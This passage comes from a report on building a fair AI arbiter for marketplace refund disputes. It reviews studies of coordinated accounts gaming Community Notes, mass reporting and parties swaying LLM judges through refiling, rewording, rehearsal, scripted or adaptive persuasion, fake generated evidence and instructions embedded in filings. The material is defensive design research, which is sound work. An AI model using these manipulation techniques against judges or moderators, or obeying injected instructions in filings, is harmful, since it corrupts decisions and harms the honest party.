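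The operator should also ask what would happen if each secret leaked. If cheats learned how the arbiter compares photographs, they would have an advantage until the operator changed the method. eBay's unannounced policy of granting every first appeal against a strike was much more vulnerable to a leak. A secret like that is an unpublished rule, and the operator should replace it with one it is willing to publish. The marketplace also shouldn't let anyone who enters or checks evidence both know the arbiter's exact thresholds and have a stake in who wins, as Colombia's municipal officials did.

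## Groups that fake agreement or flood the system

Even if an operator keeps its thresholds away from everyone with a stake in the result, it can lose control of a decision that depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose the marketplace removes a product review when a majority of voting users say it is unfair. Forty users vote to keep a review and ten vote to remove it. The seller it criticises then votes with 31 accounts of his own, which cost him $93 a month at $3 each, and the review is removed by 41 votes to 40.

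This vote satisfied May's anonymity condition, since it made no difference who cast which vote. But May's theorem is about people, and the marketplace can count only accounts. Requiring more votes makes the attack harder, but it also makes it harder for honest users to reach a result, because they have one account each and most never vote. The seller may not need false accounts if he can call on a few dozen loyal customers.

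Counting complaints is worse than counting votes because people can vote either way, but those who read a review and see nothing wrong with it don't file a report saying so.

### How bridging works

Bridging, the method behind Community Notes on X, requires support from people who usually disagree, so extra votes from one camp add little. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems. Volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The core of X's software predicts the rating r that rater u will give note n:

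r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings, about 0.17 in practice.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how readily this person calls any note helpful.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a scale that runs through zero. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

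The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without anyone labelling the raters as left or right. The resulting scale still matches politics well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democratic members' posts on the other.

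A note qualifies for display if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The fitting procedure penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fₙ, so if a shared viewpoint can explain why raters liked a note, the formula attributes much of their support to viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty also acts like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note, so a note needs a fair number of real ratings to reach 0.40.

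For a small example, suppose that every rater is at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale and is neither lenient nor harsh. Keeping those positions fixed, the formula gives a new note these scores:

| Ratings received | Helpfulness iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 "helpful", all from one side | 0.31 | 0.77 | No |
| 1,000 "helpful", all from one side | 0.37 | 0.92 | No |
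| 10 "helpful" from each side | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the raters' shared viewpoint explains much of their enthusiasm. Another 980 supporters from the same side add only 0.06 to the note's helpfulness score, and in this example no number of them could raise it above 0.37. In the third row, people on both sides gave the same rating, so viewpoint can't explain it.

### Faking agreement across the divide

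This method is vulnerable because the software infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. If one person controls several accounts whose histories place them on opposite sides, their agreement looks like agreement between opponents.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily such a group could raise note scores in X's Community Notes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X. The study ran simulations on X's public data from January 2025 and did not manipulate notes on the live platform. Among recent notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings per note could lift up to 10.7% over the 0.40 threshold.

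The 10.7% figure applies if the accounts can take up any position that real raters hold. It drops to 7.0% if they are limited to the narrower range that the simulated accounts actually reached. The attack works mainly on mediocre or undecided notes. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the median. At most 1.0% of notes in the lowest-scoring quarter were vulnerable, including none of those that had scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

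Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, which covers ten phone-verified accounts for a month at $3 each and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. This estimate covers only beating the core formula. It leaves out X's other checks and the additional ratings a note attracts once the public can see it, which may cause the note to be hidden again. But the true minimum may be lower, because a group could spread the cost of its accounts over many notes and the researchers' method of choosing ratings was approximate.

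They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the formula in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, and the note's score, iₙ, is the height of that line at the centre of the viewpoint scale. A single low rating at one end can tilt the line and raise it in the middle. Since lukewarm support can also lower a score, as Laprevotte found, volunteers can't always tell whether their rating will raise or lower a note's score.

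### Defences and what they cost honest users

The most promising defence is for the system to choose who rates what. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, then recalculates the note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Members of a coordinated group can still rate whatever they like, but they can't arrange to be in the sample. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if the sample included 1% of contributors, a group would need 100 times as many accounts, raising its cost per note from $30.50 to about $3,000.

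Honest users can keep rating freely under this system, but solicited ratings are scarce. Laprevotte required three solicited ratings to grade a note, and only 635 of the 11,498 notes in one set had them. Small samples are also unreliable. If 80% of contributors would find a note helpful, a random sample of five will lack a majority for it about 6% of the time. An operator therefore has to interrupt more people with requests, wait longer for answers or accept that the check will block some good notes.

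A marketplace that uses crowds of jurors can easily apply the same idea by assigning jurors to cases at random. A seller's friends may still sign up as jurors, but they will rarely get his case.

X also looks for correlated raters, which are accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see whether it changes much. The pattern becomes clearer the longer a group reuses its accounts. This defence therefore works best against sustained campaigns, which would otherwise take the least effort per note, and less well against a group that acts once.

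Honest people with a common interest also behave alike. Ten nurses who follow health rumours may rate the same notes identically because they all know the subject. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters return to the same authors far more than chance would predict. As people rated more notes, the number of different authors they covered levelled off at about 428, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. Overlap between two accounts is therefore weak evidence of collusion. An operator that suspects a group should start by leaving the group's ratings out of one score, so that any honest raters in it lose some influence but keep their accounts.

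A related check recalculates note scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, about 1,300 of some 1.3 million people. If a note's score then falls too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. Support from these raters therefore counts for less, though many of them are presumably the programme's most dedicated volunteers.

X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. This protects against errors in how the formula judges one-sided support, but does little against a group whose accounts already appear to be split between both sides. It can also hold back good notes on subjects that one side ignores. If 30 people rate a note and only three come from one side, the note can't appear even if all 30 found it helpful.

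Operators can also make accounts harder to get, for example by requiring older accounts or stricter phone checks, but some honest people will fail those checks. Puzzles that block automated rating annoy everyone who has to solve them. A higher threshold protects against small groups but delays good notes or keeps them hidden. This does lasting harm, because people stop writing notes that nobody sees. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) that note writers are more likely to continue if X publishes their notes.

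### Voting good notes down

A group can also hide a good note by rating it "not helpful", and this is easier than promoting a bad one. Laprevotte simulated both attacks on his own version of X's core formula, using accounts with an established rating history. A single account could remove 24.4% of published notes. Ten accounts could remove 82.9%, but could push only 18.3% of pending notes over the threshold. His version reproduces X's decisions only moderately well, so the gap between the two attacks is more reliable than the exact percentages.

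Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression on a larger scale. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each a true helpfulness or viewpoint, and ran X's published code on the resulting 1.8 million ratings. Some raters reversed their ratings of any note good enough to publish. Because the researchers had set the true values, they could count the helpful notes that the code failed to publish.

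When bad raters made up a fifth of all raters and targeted only notes with one viewpoint, X's code published about 1% of those notes, down from about 20%. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. If the honest raters were also polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters making up as little as 5% of the total could suppress nearly all the targeted notes.

X's code filters out raters as unreliable if their ratings match the final result less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were rare. In the version of the simulation where they attacked all good notes, it failed when they reached about 12% of raters, because their votes were changing the results enough for their own ratings to pass. Any filter that measures reliability by agreement with the result will fail this way if bad raters are deciding the result.

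The 5–20% range is a share of everyone who rates, so even the low end is a large group. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues give an updated count of 1,408,000 users who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, and 5% of that would be about 70,000 accounts. A group that wanted to hide one particular note would need far fewer, as Laprevotte's simulation shows. Truong and colleagues' results are better read as a warning about what a large partisan movement could do to a whole class of notes, with or without a central organiser.

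### Evidence from real ratings

Those figures all come from simulated attacks. Nudo and colleagues instead took the roughly 184 million real ratings that X had published by December 2025 and reran X's code after deleting the most active raters. About 20% of raters had supplied 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were also more politically one-sided than the rest, judging by whose posts they defended.

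Removing ten of the more than one million raters hid 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had been on public display, or 3%. Nobody has shown that those ten did anything wrong. They may have been conscientious volunteers, and deleting their work would change some close results anyway. But the experiment shows how much a few accounts can affect the results, and someone could gain influence honestly by rating more than everyone else. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving very active raters less weight.

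The clearest account of apparent abuse is Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, which covers the 2024 UK general election. Five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful and submitted their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. An unusually large share of the targeted notes stopped being displayed.

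Identical wording and accounts that appear only for an election are good evidence of coordination. The five accounts' effect is less clear. Indicator couldn't establish who ran them, and reports that some of their objections were correct and some of their attempts failed. Notes also often disappear without any known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. Notes on political posts were more likely to disappear than others.

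Chuai and colleagues found that a note attracts a burst of new ratings as soon as it appears. People who usually agree with its author become more supportive, and people who usually disagree become less so. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of ratings in the four hours before and after display, but when the researchers reran the code without their later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers suspect partisan or strategic rating, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias, honest disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data. An arbiter that treated every burst of opposition as an attack would silence many sincere critics.

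### Each side gets a veto

Even if nobody cheats, requiring agreement lets either camp block a note by withholding its support. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. X's system displayed them too rarely compared with other notes. In their earlier paper, they reported how many US notes reached "helpful" status by subject:

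| Subject of the note | Share rated helpful |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| War between Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Conflict between Israel and the Palestinians | 5.5% |

Some of this gap may be justified, since people probably write more weak or purely partisan notes about candidates than about scams, and a good system would reject those. But the veto also blocks corrections of plain errors. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim from June 2026 that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes correcting it, but none appeared because the raters couldn't agree, even though anyone could check the fact.

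If people can't agree on a note under a post, the post stays up without a correction, which may be tolerable. But a refund dispute has to end in a decision, and if that decision needed the support of both buyers and sellers, whichever side benefited from delay could refuse. So the marketplace should decide disputes on the evidence. It could still use bridging for questions without a factual answer, such as whether its example of an unfair review seems reasonable to both buyers and sellers. It would need a fallback for when they don't agree, and should choose one knowing that the side the fallback favours will have a reason to block agreement.

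### Rewarding raters who match the result

Since September 2022, X has scored contributors by whether their ratings match each note's eventual result, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. This is meant to give influence to people with good judgment, but contributors can also raise their score by guessing how others will rate a note.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the choice with a simple model. In slightly simpler notation, a contributor reports

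a = w·r + (1 − w)·m

where r is her honest rating, m is the result she expects and w is the weight she gives to her own opinion. If she considers a note helpful (r = 1), expects the system to reject it (m = 0) and has a w of 0.6, she reports 0.6, which is closest to "somewhat helpful". They assume that w falls as a subject becomes more controversial, so the system loses the most honest information on the subjects where it most needs dissent.

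The evidence from X fits the model. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between a rater's agreement with a note's viewpoint and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

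This doesn't prove that the scores caused the change. The new policy applied to every contributor, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and X opened the programme to many more people in the same months. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing existing raters with new ones, and found that the existing raters' positions moved more. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer, though that would have given them no particular reason to avoid controversial notes.

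Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting contributors by how consistent they are. Their method predicts each rating from the contributor's leniency and viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the prediction. Someone who always disagrees with the majority for the same reasons therefore keeps her influence. In tests on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

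However, a consistent rater isn't necessarily an honest one. An account run by software could stick to one viewpoint more consistently than any person, so this weighting might give more influence to the accounts that Selvam and colleagues worry about. An operator that adopted it would still need solicited ratings. The operator could also occasionally test raters on cases whose facts it has established independently, such as a parcel whose delivery the courier filmed. These tests would reward accuracy, but only on subjects where someone can establish the facts.

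### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed a different way to decide when a note has enough support. His rule compares a pending note with notes that X has already published. It uses eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

- how strongly raters support the note, allowing for their usual leniency;
- how strongly they oppose it;
- how many have rated it;
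- how many of those are far from the centre.

The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions. Its evidence must be at least as good on all eight measures as that of five published notes. No note that X has rejected as unhelpful may have evidence that is as good or better. The note must have a minimum amount of support, and it must still pass after one imaginary rating of maximum opposition is added on either side.

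This helps notes that people like but few have rated. Laprevotte found that about a third of the undecided notes that passed X's other main checks were rated well enough to be published but had too few ratings, and often never got more. He tested his rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670, and included about three quarters of those X had chosen. For notes that both published, his rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Speed matters because a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%, according to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite.

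Laprevotte used solicited ratings to check the quality of the 35,945 notes that only his rule published. Contributors rated them helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published. All of X's published notes together scored 90.8%, so the notes that only his rule published were somewhat worse than X's usual standard.

The rule makes notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. If X kept publishing the notes it does now and added those that pass the rule, one established account could hide 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4.0%. Laprevotte can reduce this promotion by also requiring a note to pass with one supporting rating removed. Five accounts could then promote 11.9%, but the rule would add only 19,927 notes and lose almost all of its speed advantage. An operator has to decide which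 mistake is worse. For warnings under posts, a false warning may do more harm than a missing one, which would favour the stricter version.

The proposed rule is unlikely to end the veto. It still relies on support from both sides, and the notes it rejected from those X had published were more contested than the notes it added. The test also reused old ratings, so it couldn't show how contributors would respond to the additional notes or how groups would adapt to the rule.

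### Mass reporting

Reports help an arbiter decide where to look, but they become dangerous when the arbiter decides the result by counting them. Fifty fans of a singer could then hide a hostile review for a weekend by reporting it. The arbiter can't solve this by looking for false accounts, because the fans are real people and may be sincere.

The fiftieth report of the same review usually adds very little information. If the fans came from one group chat, they would probably all have reported it whether or not it broke a rule. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If any two reports have a correlation of ρ, then n reports carry about as much information as

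n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, a hundred reports are worth about two. Even at 0.1, they are worth about nine. The operator won't know ρ exactly, but it can make a rough estimate from how often the same accounts have reported the same things before, and whether the reports arrived together or through the same link. Similar wording is a weaker clue, because honest people share templates and a coordinated group can have a language model reword each report.

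A simpler approach is to open one case for each reported item, however many people report it. The arbiter lists each rule the reporters say the item broke and each fact they offer, then decides once. If fifty people report a review as "offensive", the arbiter has one allegation to check. If another person reports that the reviewer never bought the product, that is a new allegation and deserves its own answer. The arbiter leaves the review up until it decides, then sends every reporter the same decision.

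Grouping also protects the reviewers' time. If a person needs three minutes to read a report and look at the item, 10,000 separate reports would take 500 hours. X applies a similar principle to AI note writers. R Street Institute counted 27 AI accounts enrolled to write notes. Their notes go through the same human ratings as everyone else's, so writing more notes doesn't by itself get more of them shown, although each one still takes up raters' attention.

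The arbiter should group reports only if they concern the same item or event. The forty buyers of the faulty kettle are each reporting a different parcel, so their complaints should count separately. Together they are strong evidence that the seller has a bad batch.

Serious and urgent allegations need separate treatment. If a post reveals someone's home address, leaving it up over a weekend could put that person in danger, so the arbiter should hide it quickly and then have a human review it. The arbiter should do this after a single credible report, but not for rudeness, even if a thousand people report it. Because urgency then depends on what is alleged, a group gains nothing by recruiting more people to repeat the allegation.

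Groups can also exploit a rule of one case per item. A seller's friends could file a weak complaint about his listing, wait for the arbiter to dismiss it, and rely on that decision when a real victim complains. The arbiter should therefore reopen a case whenever somebody brings new evidence, and answer further copies of the old complaint with the existing decision. It can keep the number of reports from affecting the outcome without deciding whether to penalise people who repeatedly file baseless ones.

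## Submissions written to sway the model

Opening one case per item stops fifty people from getting fifty decisions about the same review, but one buyer can still file the same claim five times, or try out ten drafts at home and file the one that works.

A party can influence an AI arbiter through its filings by choosing wording the model favours, rehearsing against the same or a similar model, resubmitting a losing claim, generating evidence, or sending more material than the other side can answer. Some filings also contain instructions addressed to the model, which the arbiter should treat as part of the evidence and never follow.

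### How often a model reverses itself

Refiling an identical claim makes sense only if the model might answer differently. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 split decisions of US appeals courts into short summaries with arguments for both sides. They gave each summary to three models 20 times, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the model weighed the arguments.

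These figures overstate what a party could expect from trying again. A dispute counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, and all 500 disputes had divided the original judges. The three models are also long out of date. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), was unstable on 14 of 50 disputes.

Newer models are usually steadier. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in every run of Posner and Saran's car accident case. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that left 774 reviews unfinished had admitted it, said nothing about it or claimed to have finished. It judged each review eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The most recent measurement, from November, is in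 *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tested five decision models that return a choice without written reasoning. Each model was asked twice to pick the better answer in 50 pairs. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of pairs.

Close cases are still a problem because an AI judge may decide them differently when it sees them again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used an AI judge to compare two models of nearly equal quality, and 21.2% of the results on individual prompts changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model marked chemistry answers five times and changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once, always on answers to which it gave roughly even odds. A party may therefore gain a lot by refiling a borderline claim, though little by refiling a hopeless one.

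Human judges vary too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most judges decided similar bail cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the cases weren't identical. But a defendant can't keep putting the same request to the same judge in quick succession.

### Wording, order and sympathy

The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 different losses, phrasing each question nine ways. The answer stayed the same across all the phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and loss. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", which means trying different phrasings until the model gives the desired answer.

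That result is less alarming for an arbiter than it looks. Fourteen of the fifteen models were open ones with little training beyond the basic stage. The other, GPT-4, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 losses. Some phrasings would also confuse people, such as asking whether they disagree that someone is not covered. On the marketplace, the operator writes the question, so a seller can vary only his own account of the facts. Priest's reworded bank complaints are a closer test, and changing their style changed few of the decisions about money. Still, an operator can't avoid the problem just by buying a bigger model, since *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 AI judges and found that size did not predict stability.

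The order of the two sides' statements also matters. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 15 hard appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Each judge read an argument for both sides. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, and 58% with a small version of GPT-5 that did very little reasoning. With most of the larger models, neither position had a clear advantage, so a party couldn't gain just by going first.

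In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested whether a model favours victims and defers to prestige. Liu wrote short invented cases, changed one detail at a time, and averaged ten valid answers per version from each of five models (two versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1). In one case, a student lends a classmate her tablet. When the classmate broke it, the models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale, although the student's behaviour was the same in both versions. People in a comparable experiment raised their ratings by about 0.5 points.

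The prestige tests changed a company's standing, a defendant's job or an expert's university:

| Detail changed | Effect on the models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company, not an ordinary one, is sued for discrimination | Damages about 1.5 to 3 times higher | About 3 times higher |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence between 3 months shorter and a year longer | About 8 months longer |
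| The expert for the defence is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier on a ten-point scale | 1.5 points likelier |

The models were mostly less impressed by prestige than people were, and at least as sympathetic to victims. However, ten answers are too few to measure small differences when the answers vary so much. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Claude gave no usable answers in the embezzlement and expert cases. A higher opinion of a victim's character would matter on the marketplace only if it affected the refund, and Liu did not test whether it does. Still, a party can easily add a sad story or an impressive job title to a claim, so the arbiter has good reason to keep such details out of the file.

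### What another try is worth

Suppose a buyer has a weak claim that wins 10% of the time. If the buyer can file it five times and the readings are independent, the chance of losing every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the buyer has a 41% chance of winning at least once. With ten tries, that chance rises to 65%.

One binding hearing brings it back to 10%. The arbiter can go further by reading the file five times within that hearing and following the majority. The claim then needs at least three wins out of five:

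10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Alternatively, the arbiter can read the file twice, once with the buyer's statement first and once with the seller's, and decide only if the results agree. The weak claim wins both readings 1% of the time and loses both 81% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the readings disagree and the arbiter should pass the case to a person. Counting a disagreement as a loss for the buyer would favour sellers. An arbiter that takes a majority of five readings should also vary the order, because repeating the same order wouldn't remove any effect the order has.

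All of this assumes that the readings are independent. But a 10% success rate could mean that the model always gets one weak claim in ten wrong and always gets the other nine right. Neither refiling nor a majority vote would then change the result. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports such repeated errors on a set of 30 questions about contracts. One model answered 24 of them the same way every time and got three of those wrong, while another answered 25 the same way every time and got four wrong.

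Different models share errors as well. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) had six models predict a hidden clause in each of 119 commercial contracts. The models were right 87% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.54, and all six got the same five contracts wrong. The last column of the table shows how that correlation would affect the weak claim, assuming that all readings share a single result 54% of the time and are independent otherwise.

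| Procedure | Weak claim wins, independent readings | Weak claim wins, correlation of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Five filings, one win is enough | 41% | 24% |
| One binding reading | 10% | 10% |
| One hearing, majority of five readings | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| One hearing, buyer must win in both orders | 1% | 5.9% |

When errors are correlated, taking the majority of five readings removes less than half of the wrong results, compared with nine tenths when errors are independent. Readings by a single model probably share even more errors than readings by six models. A majority vote can also hurt an honest party with an unusual claim. If a good claim wins only 40% of single readings, it wins just 32% of hearings decided by a majority of five.

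The single hearing is therefore the most important safeguard and the easiest to apply. To enforce it, the marketplace should identify a dispute by its order number and item, so that a buyer can't get a new hearing by changing the heading or using another account. If an appeal is merely another reading and only buyers appeal, the weak claim's chance of winning rises from 10% to 19%. The chance stays at 10% if the losing side always appeals, because the second reading then decides every case.

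The arbiter can then read each file in both orders and use more readings only when the two results differ. These extra readings should come from different models, because *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, found that disagreement among nine models predicted an unstable verdict better than one model's inconsistency did. The operator should also keep every reading, including those in the minority. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a chat window presents one answer and hides how much the answers vary.

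### Rehearsing and arguing back

Even if filings are limited, a seller with access to the arbiter's model, or one like it, can test ten drafts in private and file the best. If the results vary only by chance, testing doesn't help, because the draft that won in private is no more likely than the others to win at the hearing. If the results depend on the wording, the winning draft will probably win again. Making an arbiter more consistent therefore makes refiling less effective, but it also makes private testing more useful.

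The operator can make rehearsing submissions less useful by keeping the parties' original wording from the arbiter. For example, a separate model can restate both accounts in the same plain style, and the arbiter can decide from those versions after each party has corrected its own. The operator can also test the arbiter by rewording a sample of closed files without changing the facts, then having the arbiter decide them again. If many results change, parties can gain an advantage by rehearsing their wording.

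Arguing with the arbiter after it has decided is more dangerous. In *Jagged Judges*, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google gave verdicts on borderline material, such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI. They changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or altered it trivially. Scripted objections over up to ten turns changed 25% to 71%, depending on the task, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. The most effective opening was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Where a correct answer was known, 70% of the adaptive persuader's changes were for the worse.

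The researchers had picked difficult items, so the figures for scripted objections are higher than they would be on ordinary cases. On one unselected sample, those objections worked 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader did just as well. The study also offers some indirect evidence on whether it helps a party to rehearse with the arbiter's own model. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded itself to change 70% of its verdicts, compared with 47% for other companies' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was less successful against itself (19%) than against other companies' models (36%). Access to the same model may therefore be a large advantage with some arbiters and none with others.

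An arbiter shouldn't let a party debate with it alone, and it should be careful about what it reads on appeal. Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against the decision it had reached. When the prompt included that earlier decision, the model reversed itself 55% of the time with its larger reasoning budget. When it read the same facts and argument without the earlier decision, it did so 11% of the time. GPT-5.1 was slightly more likely to change its mind without the earlier decision, so the effect depends on the model. Until an operator has tested its own arbiter, the safest appeal is a fresh reading of both sides' files without the first result.

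### Generated evidence

Having the model read a case several times doesn't protect against a convincing fake, because the model will accept it every time. Zhang and colleagues heard in interviews that buyers on Chinese shopping platforms already send AI-generated fakes. To falsely claim that a kettle arrived broken, a buyer once needed a broken kettle to photograph or some skill at editing. If a convincing image now costs ten cents, false $100 claims break even if one in a thousand succeeds, ignoring the risk to the buyer's account. Sellers can also fake evidence, such as a repairer's letter that blames the buyer.

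Trying to judge whether an image looks real is a poor defence. Image generators keep improving, and phones automatically sharpen and brighten honest photographs. The arbiter should instead ask where each item came from:

- Photographs: the marketplace's app can take the picture itself and record the time and order number. If a buyer uploads an existing picture, the arbiter can compare it with those in earlier claims and ask for another angle. Missing camera data proves nothing, since many messaging apps remove it.
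- Documents: the arbiter can get a delivery record directly from the courier, or ask a repair shop to confirm its letter.
- Expensive goods: the marketplace can have someone inspect the item before it pays. A photograph taken in the app shows only what was in front of the camera, which might be another buyer's broken kettle.

These checks cost money and take time, so the marketplace should match them to the amount at stake. It should also let people without a recent phone prove damage in another way. An honest buyer may use AI to translate a complaint or correct its grammar, and the arbiter has no reason to object unless the tool changed the facts.

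### A procedure for filings

1. Each party fills in the same form, with the order number, the delivery date, what went wrong and the remedy it wants. The form doesn't ask about jobs or personal hardship unless a rule makes them relevant. The arbiter also removes file names and other labels, because research cited in *MARO* (2026) found that such cues can shift an AI judge's verdict, usually without the judge acknowledging it.
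2. The arbiter checks where images and documents came from before it reads anyone's argument.
3. It keeps evidence and argument apart. The first reading settles the facts from the evidence, and a second applies the rules and considers the arguments. A fluent seller can then argue about what a crack means for the refund but has less influence over whether the arbiter finds one.
4. It limits each argument to perhaps 300 words and requires every attachment to support a fact on the form. If a necessary document is long, the party marks the relevant page.
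5. Each side sees everything the other has filed and gets the same time to answer. If the answer contains new evidence, the other side may respond to that evidence and nothing else.

The length limit mainly protects the opponent. In a dispute over $100, a seller can generate a sixty-page reply in a minute, but a buyer who reads a page every two minutes needs two hours to read it. Volume affects the arbiter less predictably. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, Gemini 3 Pro chose the side with fewer arguments 55% to 57% of the time, while a small Qwen model chose the side with more arguments 57% to 59% of the time.

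A party may also submit an AI model's opinion that it should win. Arbel and Hoffman, who think courts can use model predictions as evidence about gaps in contracts, would require the party to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so that the opponent can run a competing query. That is sensible when both parties are companies with lawyers. In a dispute over a broken kettle, the marketplace should exclude such opinions, since the arbiter can read the case file itself.

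Some disputes don't fit a fixed form, and a person who can't tell which facts matter may leave out the important one. The form therefore needs a short space for anything else, and the arbiter needs to ask about missing information.

### Helping the party without an expert

Those gaps will usually be in the file of the party without a lawyer or other expert help. Suttle and Lillis had four AI models of varying ability write the arguments for their trials and assigned the models to sides at random, so the merits should have favoured none of them. The stronger advocate still won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

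Refund disputes probably leave less room for advocacy than appeals that divided experienced judges. It's also unclear how much the AI judges were rewarding better arguments. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, as the AI judges consistently did.

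An arbiter that helps the weaker side might seem partial to it. If it drafts the buyer's argument and then finds that argument convincing, the seller has good reason to complain. But staying silent isn't neutral in its effects either, because the result then depends on who knew what to write. The arbiter has promised to apply its rules to the facts, and it can't do that if the buyer never mentions the date the kettle failed.

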